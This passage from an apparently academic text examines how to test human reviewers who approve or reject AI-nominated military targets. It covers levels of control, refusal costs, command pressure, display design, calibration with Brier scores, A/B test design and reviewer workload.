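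The United States has conceded at the UN that an operator's consent alone is not enough. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes the US delegation as saying that an operator "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgment, if any.

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, goes further and rejects this kind of approval altogether. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels of control:

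| Level | What the human does | If the human does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that the program provides | No attack | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves a target that the program selected | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto | Attack | Unacceptable |
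| 5 | Nothing | Attack | Unacceptable |

The default changes between levels 3 and 4, but Sharkey draws his line between 2 and 3, because he expects people at level 3 to stop looking for contrary evidence. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings with an interface for Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong. Her result is good evidence against careless use of level 3, but it doesn't show that level 2 is much safer. Sharkey warns that people may just take the top target on a ranked list. The imaginary station is at level 3, so he would reject it without a test. A tester could instead show reviewers the same cases as single nominations and as unranked lists, and see whether sensitivity differs.

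Amoroso and Tamburrini, two other members of Sharkey's committee, are more permissive. Their paper *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* would make levels 1 and 2 the general rule but let states agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be acceptable for targets that people had chosen during planning. Level 4 might be acceptable for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx gun on American ships or Israel's Iron Dome. A crew under missile attack may not have time to consent to each shot. But the Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were also defensive weapons, and Sharkey blames the resulting deaths on requiring operators to veto attacks quickly.

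### Comparing refusal with approval at the screen

To compare the two responses, the tester counts the steps, seconds and explanations each requires. Suppose approving takes one click and one second, while rejecting takes 25 seconds because the reviewer must open a menu, choose a category, type a sentence and confirm. The cautious reviewer, who rejects 27 nominations in a shift, spends almost 11 extra minutes doing so. That is longer than the full windows of seven other nominations combined, and the station has no spare time. The imbalance is worse under exception, because agreeing takes no effort and a reviewer who wants to object must start by the 65th second.

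An experiment on a civilian task suggests that such small burdens change decisions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Participants could mark a figure as correct or incorrect, but half also had to type the right value whenever they marked one as incorrect. This group accepted more of the wrong figures but rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared in a statistical model that adjusted for participants' characteristics and time on task.

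The extra typing therefore seems to have shifted the criterion without making people much better or worse at recognizing errors. A programme office that looked only at accuracy would see no harm in it. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, although a larger one might have.

Reviewers also differ greatly in how they use an easy "accept" button. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes people labelling medical notes with software that suggested labels they could accept with one click. Most accepted between 10% and 20% of the wrong labels, but one person accepted 8% and another 58%. The single click may have contributed to this, though the experiment had no slower button for comparison. Because reviewers vary so much, a tester measuring the effect of a button should have the same reviewers use both a one-click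 design and a slower one.

Written reasons are still useful for correcting the database or the software. The station can prompt the reviewer for them after the window has closed, and for a random sample of approvals as well as rejections.

The tester defers some cases early in the window and others just before it closes, then follows each one in the log. The weapon should hold fire, and the case should come back with the reviewer's note and any newer footage. If the reviewer goes off shift, the case should go to someone else. The tester should also check whether the monthly statistics count deferred cases as "missed targets", because reviewers will soon stop deferring if they do.

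### Aborting after release

Sharkey lists a way to rapidly suspend or abort the attack among the necessary conditions for meaningful control. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, a supervisor also needs awareness of the situation and enough time, so testing the abort button alone is not sufficient.

The default can also change when the weapon is released. A weapon that needed consent to launch usually attacks after launch unless someone stops it, so a lost link has the same effect as an approval. A designer can reverse this by making the weapon break off when it loses contact, but an enemy could then defeat it by jamming the link. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive required a weapon to seek its operators' input or terminate the engagement if it could not complete the engagement as they intended. The tester should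 find out whether the weapon treats a lost link as such a case.

A thorough test sends the abort command at several stages, such as just after launch, halfway, at the start of the final dive and in the last seconds. It repeats each stage with a good link, a slow one and one that keeps dropping out. By the earlier formula, showing that the failure rate is below about 5% takes 60 successful aborts in a row, so covering all 12 combinations takes 720 trials. Most would have to be simulations using the weapon's real electronics and radio, with a few live flights to check the simulation.

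The tester should record the last point at which the abort works reliably under each link condition, because the decision window closes there. Averaging the results across stages would hide that point. An abort that always works in the first three stages and never in the last would score 75%, but people on the ground need to know that nobody can stop the weapon once it dives.

Some trials should also, without warning, give the reviewer a reason to abort, such as a family getting into the truck 20 seconds after release. If nobody aborts, the tester can check whether the station had already switched the reviewer's screen to the next nomination.

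### Pressure from the chain of command

To measure the effect of pressure, the tester gives the same reviewers two equally difficult sets of cases, one with pressure to approve and one without. The pressure can be a superior urging approval ("the battalion needs that road clear by noon"), a quota of strikes, or a requirement to justify every refusal in writing. Each form of pressure needs its own comparison, and half the reviewers should start with the pressured set. The superior should be someone whose opinion matters to the reviewers.

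Suppose the results are as follows:

| Condition | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.22 |
| Superior urges approval | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.81 |

The reviewers can tell wrong nominations from right ones as well as before, but they now need much stronger evidence before they refuse. Wrong attacks rise from two to four per shift. More training in recognizing trucks won't fix this, because the change came from the superior's pressure. A fall in $d'$ would have meant that the pressure made the reviewers worse at using the evidence, perhaps because they hurried. With 60 seeded errors in each condition, a drop in the share refused from 80% to 60% would probably be distinguishable from chance, but a drop to 70% might not.

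Common organizational remedies don't always help. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes studies in which students responded to events in a simulated cockpit with an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. In one study, they still followed an average of 3.9 of the aid's six wrong instructions. A further study compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs and varied the training. Students taught that they *could* check the aid followed 3.8 of six wrong instructions, and those taught that they *must* check it followed 3.3, which was not a significant improvement. Those explicitly taught about automation bias followed 2.6, a significant drop. Adding a second person or the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference. The second person also had arithmetic to do, so a colleague with no other task might have helped more.

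Making people answer for their decisions has had mixed results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found significantly less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their performance in a simulated cockpit. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) also found fewer errors when students had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

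In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Accountability can also slow decisions, which could be a problem in a 90-second window. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, accountable participants took longer to decide in a game with an AI partner.

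It also matters who asks for the account. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that in earlier studies the researcher was present as an authority figure, so participants may have been responding partly to authority. He also cites a review which found that accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the audience's views. Reviewers in a headquarters usually know what their commander wants. Having to answer to that commander may make them more obedient rather than more careful, so they should give the account to someone with no stake in the number of strikes.

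Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s show how much an authority's presence can affect obedience. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. With the experimenter in the room, 26 of 40 participants continued to the highest voltage. When he gave his orders by telephone, nine of 40 did. When two people posing as fellow participants refused, four of 40 did. A tester could copy these variations by placing the superior behind the reviewer, on the radio or out of contact, and by letting the reviewer see a colleague refuse.

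Trained professionals can also obey orders they should refuse. In 1966 Charles Hofling and colleagues had an unknown doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before the researchers stopped them. When Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment in 1977 with a familiar drug and let the nurses consult others, only two of 18 obeyed. Because the drug changed too, the studies can't show how much the chance to consult helped, but they are a good reason to compare reviewers who can call a colleague with reviewers who can't.

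Refusing under extreme pressure can mean acting without certainty, as it did for Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer on 26 September 1983. Early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the alarm.

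Petrov knew what a real attack should look like, had a second source, and could report a malfunction instead of a launch. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm. Later officers could have concluded that withholding confirmation gets you into trouble, even when you are right.

### The cost of refusing a real threat

A commander may object that if refusal is easier, reviewers will refuse to fire on real threats and people will die. That danger is real. In 1987 the captain of USS Stark held fire, and 37 of his sailors died.

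Suppose the software nominates missile launchers. Missing a real one leads to an average of five deaths and attacking the wrong vehicle leads to ten, so a wrong attack is only twice as bad as a missed target. By the criterion formula from the previous section, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2.1 should refuse only on strong evidence, rejecting about 50% of the wrong nominations and 2% of the right ones. A shift of 200 nominations would then include five wrong attacks and three missed launchers, resulting in about 66 deaths. If the reviewer instead used the criterion for a target where a wrong attack is 100 times as bad as a miss, wrong attacks would almost disappear, but 74 launchers would be missed and more than 370 people would die.

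The same calculation gives the opposite answer for a supply truck that the drone can find again tomorrow. Little is lost by letting it go, so the reviewer should refuse readily. A cumbersome "reject" button discourages refusal equally for the launcher and the truck. If the commander wants fewer refusals for launchers, it is better to tell the reviewers so and explain why, and keep the buttons equally easy to use.

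The laws of war also limit what the commander can do. An attacker must treat people as civilians when in doubt, and must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Sharkey objects to veto-only control partly because an attack that proceeds by default undermines such protections. This objection is stronger when the target is a vehicle in a village than when it is a missile flying towards a ship.

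Waiting can reduce both kinds of error. If the drone makes a second pass that provides independent evidence as good as the first, $d'$ rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, from 2.1 to 3.0. With the same criterion as before, the cautious reviewer would then catch nine of the ten wrong nominations instead of eight, and turn down eight right ones instead of 19. That is probably worth a few minutes' delay for the supply truck, but the second pass may come too late for a launcher about to fire.

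## How alternatives and uncertainty are shown

A reviewer usually sees the software's answer before examining the evidence, so the screen layout can sway the decision. For example, a drone might film a truck behind a farmhouse, with four long tubes on the truck's bed. The software classifies the tubes as rockets, but they could be irrigation pipes. A designer could present this nomination in at least five ways.

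| Form | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Single recommendation | "Attack. Rocket truck, 90%." |
| Ranked list | 1. Attack with a loitering munition. 2. Attack with artillery. 3. Look again in four minutes. 4. Do not attack. |
| Evidence without a recommendation | The uncropped video, the length of the tubes, the truck's route, the date of each report |
| Critique after the reviewer's own judgment | Nothing from the software until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then: "You approved, but the truck came from a field with a half-built irrigation line." |
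| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Rockets: right length, but no soldiers nearby. Pipes: farm setting, but the truck drove at night. |

A ranked list may well omit the option of holding fire. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes what decision-support software could generate for an officer who directs artillery and missiles: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to attack them. The officer can choose a target and a weapon from this list, but nothing on it suggests holding fire.

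Every version of the screen should therefore show "do not attack" and "look again" in a fixed place, so that they stay visible however the options are ranked. The screen should also show their drawbacks, such as when the drone can return and how far the truck could have driven by then. The tester needs some cases in which "do not attack" is the right answer and some in which "look again" is.

The order of a list affects what people choose, even when the order is wrong. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (2007), in *In Google We Trust*, rearranged search results for some students without telling them. The students still favored links near the top, even when the links' descriptions were less relevant.

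Wording can matter as much as order. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When told that the safer program would save 200 people, 72% chose it, compared with 22% when told that 400 would die. Reviewers could likewise respond differently to a screen that shows "90% match" than to one that shows "one in ten of these is something else". In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues count such framing effects among the basic risks of military decision-support software.

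### Recommendations against information

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had participants identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid gave one group a label for each aircraft (friendly, hostile or unknown), another group a recommendation on whether to engage, and a third group both. When the aid was always right, it helped all three groups about equally. When it made mistakes, the group with only the labels did better than the other two, and adding labels to the recommendation did not protect people from bad advice.

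Sarter and Schroeder found much the same among pilots in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing and ice on the tail require nearly opposite responses, so a pilot who misjudges its location can make things worse. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed information about the icing, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid, and the group with the command display did worst.

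These results favor information over recommendations, as did Rovira and colleagues' experiment with 80% reliable software. But the "information" in Crocoll and Coury's experiment was itself a conclusion. The equivalent for the truck would be the label "rockets". That label is close to a recommendation to attack, so a designer who removes the recommendation but keeps the label may gain little.

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a program that gave advice at different stages of planning. Thirty airline pilots had to reroute flights around bad weather while thinking aloud. In the first version, pilots sketched a route and the computer worked out its consequences. In the second, they could also set limits, such as a maximum level of turbulence, and ask for a route that met them. In the third,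 the computer also proposed a route on its own at the start. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers.

Smith, McCoy and Layton reviewed both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997) and found that an early suggestion affected how people assessed the weather and the alternatives, as well as which route they chose. This makes a poor suggestion hard to recover from, because the person meant to catch the error has already begun to see the situation as the software presents it. A "show raw video" button next to the recommendation may not undo this effect.

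### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people tried to make meals healthier by replacing an ingredient, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its suggestion immediately, with or without an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to request it. People in these slower conditions followed wrong suggestions significantly less often than those who saw a suggestion and explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

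Software can also critique a person's work instead of giving advice first. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1999), in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support*, tested this with 32 medical technologists who identified antibodies in blood samples. The software monitored their work and flagged steps that looked wrong. Technologists with the critiques made far fewer errors than those without. However, they did the whole analysis themselves, which gave the software many steps to check, while a reviewer who only clicks "approve" would give it almost none.

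This approach has another difficulty at a review station, because a vehicle appears on the screen only if the software has nominated it. A reviewer who knows this can record "approve" as a first judgment without looking. To get an independent judgment, the station must mix in vehicles that the software did not nominate. That adds work, so a commander might reserve it for a random sample or for targets near civilians.

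The fifth form, evidence for and against each hypothesis, has a mixed record. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people decided more accurately with such a display than with a recommendation, although they were slightly more likely to disregard help they should have used. In *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use or not use a standard method for comparing each piece of evidence with every hypothesis. Those trained in the method skipped some of its steps, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent.

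Software that fills in the columns would not skip steps, but someone still has to think of the hypotheses. If nobody has entered "pipes", the display will compare only rockets with missiles and still look balanced.

### The Air Force exercises

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) exercises, crews and software generate options for the same kinds of military problem. In the second exercise, in 2025, people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to a general cited in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Subtle errors, such as a sensor that did not suit the weather, would have made some of the software's plans unworkable.

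*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official account by Henley, reports that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 options per problem. According to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026), the tools also ranked the options by the situation and the commander's intent. Since no crew can read 300 options, the ranking largely determines which ones the crew considers. Henley adds that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. On a list of 300, this would reduce the number of invalid options from 90 to fewer than 30.

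In the third exercise, the best tool's plans were 97% "viable and tactically valid", while crews took about 19 minutes and reached 48%, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Henley does not say who judged the plans, what criteria they used, or whether they knew which plans came from software. The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% apparently describes the crews as a whole. Even if all the tools were equally good, the top score would be above their average by chance.

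Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the exercise, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The winning company had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software beforehand. The crews had about 20 pages to read and an hour for the problems, and the organizers deliberately put them under pressure. Many of the problems were outside their training. The result suggests that software can be better at quickly combining a lot of unfamiliar data, but it is weak evidence about how experienced crews perform in familiar work.

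None of these figures measures whether an operator could pick out the invalid options. A tender notice on BidNet Direct listed the planned measures for the exercise as missed opportunities, speed, errors and the operator's confidence in the solution. The organizers could have planted a few invalid plans near the top of the lists and counted how many the crews chose. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, praised the software for giving crews "a solid starting point to build from", but the flight-planning experiments give reason for concern about crews starting from the software's plans.

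Results from 2026 are less detailed so far. After an exercise in May that linked three kinds of tool, Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way but that decisions had become much faster (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) reports that specialists analyzed operators' workload data in July. Neither article gives error rates.

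In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund also uses "human on the loop" in an unusual way, to describe an arrangement in which the computer recommends, prioritizes and sequences, and the human "will then just make some final decisions". If nothing happens without those decisions, the human is still in the loop by the usual definition, but chooses from a list the computer has produced.

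### What one percentage hides

The "90%" on the truck's label could refer to several different uncertainties.

| Uncertainty | Question about the truck | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Is the picture clear enough to measure the tubes? | A lower pass or another camera |
| Classification | Are they rockets or pipes? | A view of the loading |
| Identity | Is this the truck in yesterday's intelligence report? | An unbroken track or a number plate |
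| Age of data | Is the truck still carrying what it carried yesterday? | A newer image |
| Civilian presence | Who is in the farmhouse? | Longer observation or a source on the ground |

A reviewer who sees only the percentage doesn't know which remedy to ask for. It may also cover just one row. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the tubes are rockets, 80% sure that this is the reported truck, and 85% sure that the load has not changed. If the attack depends on all three and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.85$, or 61%. The errors may not be independent, since one blurred image can spoil both the classification and the identification, but a screen that shows only the 90% still misleads the reviewer.

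The screen needs to show civilian presence separately, because the commander needs to know how many people may be inside the farmhouse. Multiplying in the chance that it is empty would not show this.

The score may not be a probability. An image classifier typically divides its confidence among the categories its developers gave it. If they included rocket trucks and fuel trucks but no pipe trucks, the classifier could give a picture of a pipe truck a 90% score for "rocket truck" only because it looks even less like a fuel truck.

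### Calibration and the Brier score

A display is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with the actual frequency. Of all the nominations it marks 80%, for example, 80% should be right. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such numbers. For each of $N$ nominations, let $p_i$ be the stated probability that nomination $i$ is right, and let $o_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average squared error:

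$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2.$$

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and always showing 50% gives 0.25. In an example with ten difficult nominations, six of which are right, one display varies its confidence from one nomination to the next and the other shows 95% every time.

| Nomination | Outcome | Graded display | Squared error | Constant display | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
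| 1 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 2 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 3 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 5 | Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| 6 | Right | 40% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 7 | Right | 40% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Wrong | 40% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| 9 | Wrong | 40% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| 10 | Wrong | 40% | 0.16 | 95% | 0.9025 |
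| **Average** | | | **0.20** | | **0.36** |

The graded display is perfectly calibrated here, since four of the five nominations it shows at 80% confidence are correct, as are two of the five it shows at 40%. The constant display shows 95% confidence for every nomination, but only 60% are correct.

Calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. If the constant display showed 60% each time, it would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the reviewer no help in deciding which nominations to doubt. Its Brier score would be 0.24. To see where the difference comes from, group the nominations by stated confidence. Let $n_k$ be the number in group $k$, $p_k$ the confidence stated for that group, $r_k$ the share of the group that is right, and $r$ the share of all nominations that are right. Then

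$$B = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-r_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(r_k-r)^2 \;+\; r(1-r).$$

The first sum is the miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the display separates better nominations from worse ones. The score is $0-0.04+0.24=0.20$ for the graded display and $0.1225-0+0.24\approx0.36$ for the display that always shows 95%.

Resolution is especially important at the imaginary station, where 95% of nominations are right. A display that showed "95%" for every nomination would be perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.0475. A manufacturer could advertise both facts, although the display would not help the reviewer tell right nominations from wrong ones. A tester should therefore report how far a display improves on $r(1-r)$, the score it would get by always showing $r$, the overall share of nominations that are right.

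Ten cases are enough to explain the arithmetic but too few to test a display. If four out of five nominations are right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Checking an 80% rating to within about five percentage points takes around 250 nominations with that rating.

### Whether people use the confidence they see

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested a confidence display in the icing task. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half also saw its confidence change as the situation developed. Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. A reviewer must do something similar when new footage contradicts a nomination.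 But the pilots could feel the aircraft respond to a mistake, and a reviewer may get no such feedback until after the strike.

Even an overall reliability figure is better than none. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied an aid to help soldiers avoid shooting at their own side. The aid recognizes a friendly soldier by a radio reply and shows "unknown" if none comes. An "unknown" target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend with a broken transponder. The researchers varied the aid's reliability for 24 participants and told half of them what it was. Those who were told adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

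Showing an AI's confidence can also change people's confidence in their own decisions. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence moved towards the level the AI displayed. The effect could persist after the AI was removed, though immediate feedback on whether decisions were right weakened it. A reviewer who reports being 90% sure may therefore be repeating the confidence shown on the screen. A tester can check by asking for the reviewer's confidence before showing the software's in some cases, and calculating a Brier score for each.

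Language models can also state a confidence, in words or numbers, that has little to do with how often they are right. Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer the very difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* and state their confidence in each answer. The leading models of early 2025 got most of the answers wrong but usually reported high confidence. Later models know much more, so those results no longer describe them, but better answers don't guarantee better calibration. A tester has to measure calibration again for each model and each kind of intelligence question.

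Some evidence suggests that designers can improve this. Steyvers and colleagues also reworded a model's explanations to sound only as confident as the model's internal probabilities warranted. People were then better at judging which answers to believe. This helps only if those probabilities are informative for the case at hand.

### Comparing two versions of the screen

To choose between two screens, a tester can run an A/B test, in which reviewers use both versions on equivalent cases. For example, version A might show a single recommendation with its percentage, while version B shows the evidence for and against each hypothesis, the age of each item, and a separate estimate of civilian presence. The tester prepares two equally difficult sets of cases, X and Y, and divides the reviewers into four groups.

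| Group | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with set X | B with set Y |
| 2 | A with set Y | B with set X |
| 3 | B with set X | A with set Y |
| 4 | B with set Y | A with set X |

No reviewer sees a case twice, but every case appears equally often in both versions. Practice and fatigue also affect both versions equally. The first DASH exercise lacked this balance. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that crews worked first without assistance and then with the new tools on similar scenarios. Average decision time fell by a factor of seven. Practice alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but it could explain part of it, and it could fully account for a modest gain in accuracy.

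The tester compares sensitivity ($d'$), decision time and workload. Each session is one shift of 200 nominations with ten errors. The results might look like this:

| Version | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | $d'$ | Average time | Workload rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 18 s | 42 |
| B | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 31 s | 55 |

Version B stops two more wrong attacks per shift without losing more legitimate targets. It also raises total reviewing time in a five-hour shift from 60 minutes to 103. The tester and the commander should agree beforehand how much extra time and workload is acceptable, because once the results are in, each side can pick the measure that supports its preference.

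If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the differences between reviewers' two $d'$ scores, and $\delta$ is the smallest average difference worth finding, the number of reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $\sigma=0.8$ and $\delta=0.5$, the tester needs 21 reviewers, or 24 to fill the four groups equally.

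Even when the order is balanced, reviewers who start with version B may learn to look for contrary evidence and keep doing so with version A, which would make A look better than it is. If the difference between the versions depends on which one came first, the tester should rely mainly on each reviewer's first session, which will require more reviewers.

### More information takes more time

A commander may object that a fuller screen slows and tires the reviewer. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) studied this trade-off in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Online participants searched buildings in a simulated mission and chose light or heavy armor before entering each one. Searching took three seconds in light armor and seven in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armor added a 20-second penalty. A robot inspected each building first and was right 70% of the time.

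Each person did three missions of 15 buildings, in random order, with a different display in each. The simplest display showed the robot's finding and its recommendation. The next added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed. The fullest also included seven thermal images from inside the building, so the participant could check for gunmen directly. Among the 196 people in the analysis, the fullest display led to the best choices and the slowest responses.

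Gunmen were in half of the buildings, so a building the robot reported as empty still had a 30% chance of containing them. The simplest display did not show this risk. Following the robot's advice to wear light armor therefore took an average of $3 + 0.3\times20 = 9$ seconds, two more than wearing heavy armor. Participants did not know the robot's error rate, but anyone who knew it and had no images should have worn heavy armor every time.

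The evidence on trust and workload is less direct. Akash and colleagues inferred trust from whether participants followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to respond, without asking them about either. In their model, responses took an average of 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. But a person who spends three seconds looking at thermal images may just be careful. The researchers say that people thought harder about the riskier recommendation, and their model also treats that extra thought as workload.

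They also excluded 25 people who took more than about 40 seconds over any response, judging that they were probably not paying attention. Some of them may have been studying the images, in which case the results understate how much time the fullest display requires. Even so, a delay of a few seconds seems acceptable in a 90-second window. Participants in Mercado and colleagues' experiment on unmanned vehicles did not slow down when they saw more of the agent's reasoning.

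Akash and colleagues also built a display that changed its level of detail based on its estimates of the user's trust and workload. In further experiments with 197 participants, the three versions of this display fell between the simplest and fullest displays in both the quality and the speed of decisions. With one version, participants made better decisions than with the middle display but took longer. A designer can use this method to choose a compromise between quality and speed, but it doesn't remove the trade-off. At a review station, the software would also withhold evidence from people it classified as overloaded, and they may be taking longest because they have noticed something wrong.

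## How much one reviewer can handle

A display that adds 13 seconds to each review does little harm if nominations arrive far apart. In a busy hour the extra seconds add up, and a reviewer who falls behind has to hurry, skip checks or let nominations lapse.

Workload is the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. It depends on the person as well as the task. For example, 40 nominations an hour may overwhelm a new reviewer but leave an experienced one with attention to spare. A tester has to find the point where the load becomes too heavy and the point where it is so light that the reviewer's attention drifts.

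### Measuring workload

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their effort and frustration, and how badly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. They then go through the 15 possible pairs of these six items and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If someone gives item $i$ the rating $r_i$ and picks it $w_i$ times, the score is

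$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i.$$

Many researchers skip the paired comparisons and average the six ratings. The questionnaire detects strain that people notice and remember. A reviewer who unknowingly approves three wrong nominations will report a good performance, which lowers the workload score.

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves over. The tester might ask reviewers to press a key whenever a small light comes on, and treat slow or missed responses as a sign that the nominations are taking up nearly all their attention. But the light is a distraction, and some reviewers will neglect the nominations to watch it. A task that is already part of the job, such as answering questions from a commander, is better.

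A tester can follow physiological signals from one nomination to the next without interrupting the work. Under mental effort, the pupils widen, the heartbeat usually becomes more regular and the brain's electrical rhythms change. But pupils also react to a brighter screen, and the heart also reacts to heat, coffee and fear.

Utilization is the share of working time a reviewer spends on tasks. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once utilization passed 70%. Utilization is easy to estimate from the station's log, but the estimate can miss time spent without clicking, such as 40 seconds staring at a blurred image. A minute on a hard case also counts the same as a minute on an easy one.

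These measures often disagree. Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens pointed out in 1988 that people who try harder may perform better but also report a higher workload, so higher ratings aren't always a sign of a problem. Gerald Matthews and colleagues (2015) recorded many measures while people operated a simulated ground vehicle. Most measures changed when the task became harder, but they correlated only weakly with one another.

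Averaging the workload measures into a single number would therefore be a mistake. The tester can present equally difficult cases at 10, 20, 30 and 40 nominations an hour and see where reviewers start to miss more seeded errors. These measures then help explain the result. For example, if misses rise while utilization stays low and the ratings climb, the cases may be too hard to read on that screen, and adding staff won't make them easier to read.

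### The queue at the review station

Suppose the reviewer at the imaginary station checks the uncropped video and a second source for every nomination, which takes 75 seconds on average. Forty nominations an hour take up 3,000 of the 3,600 seconds, a utilization of 83%. That appears to leave ten minutes an hour to spare.

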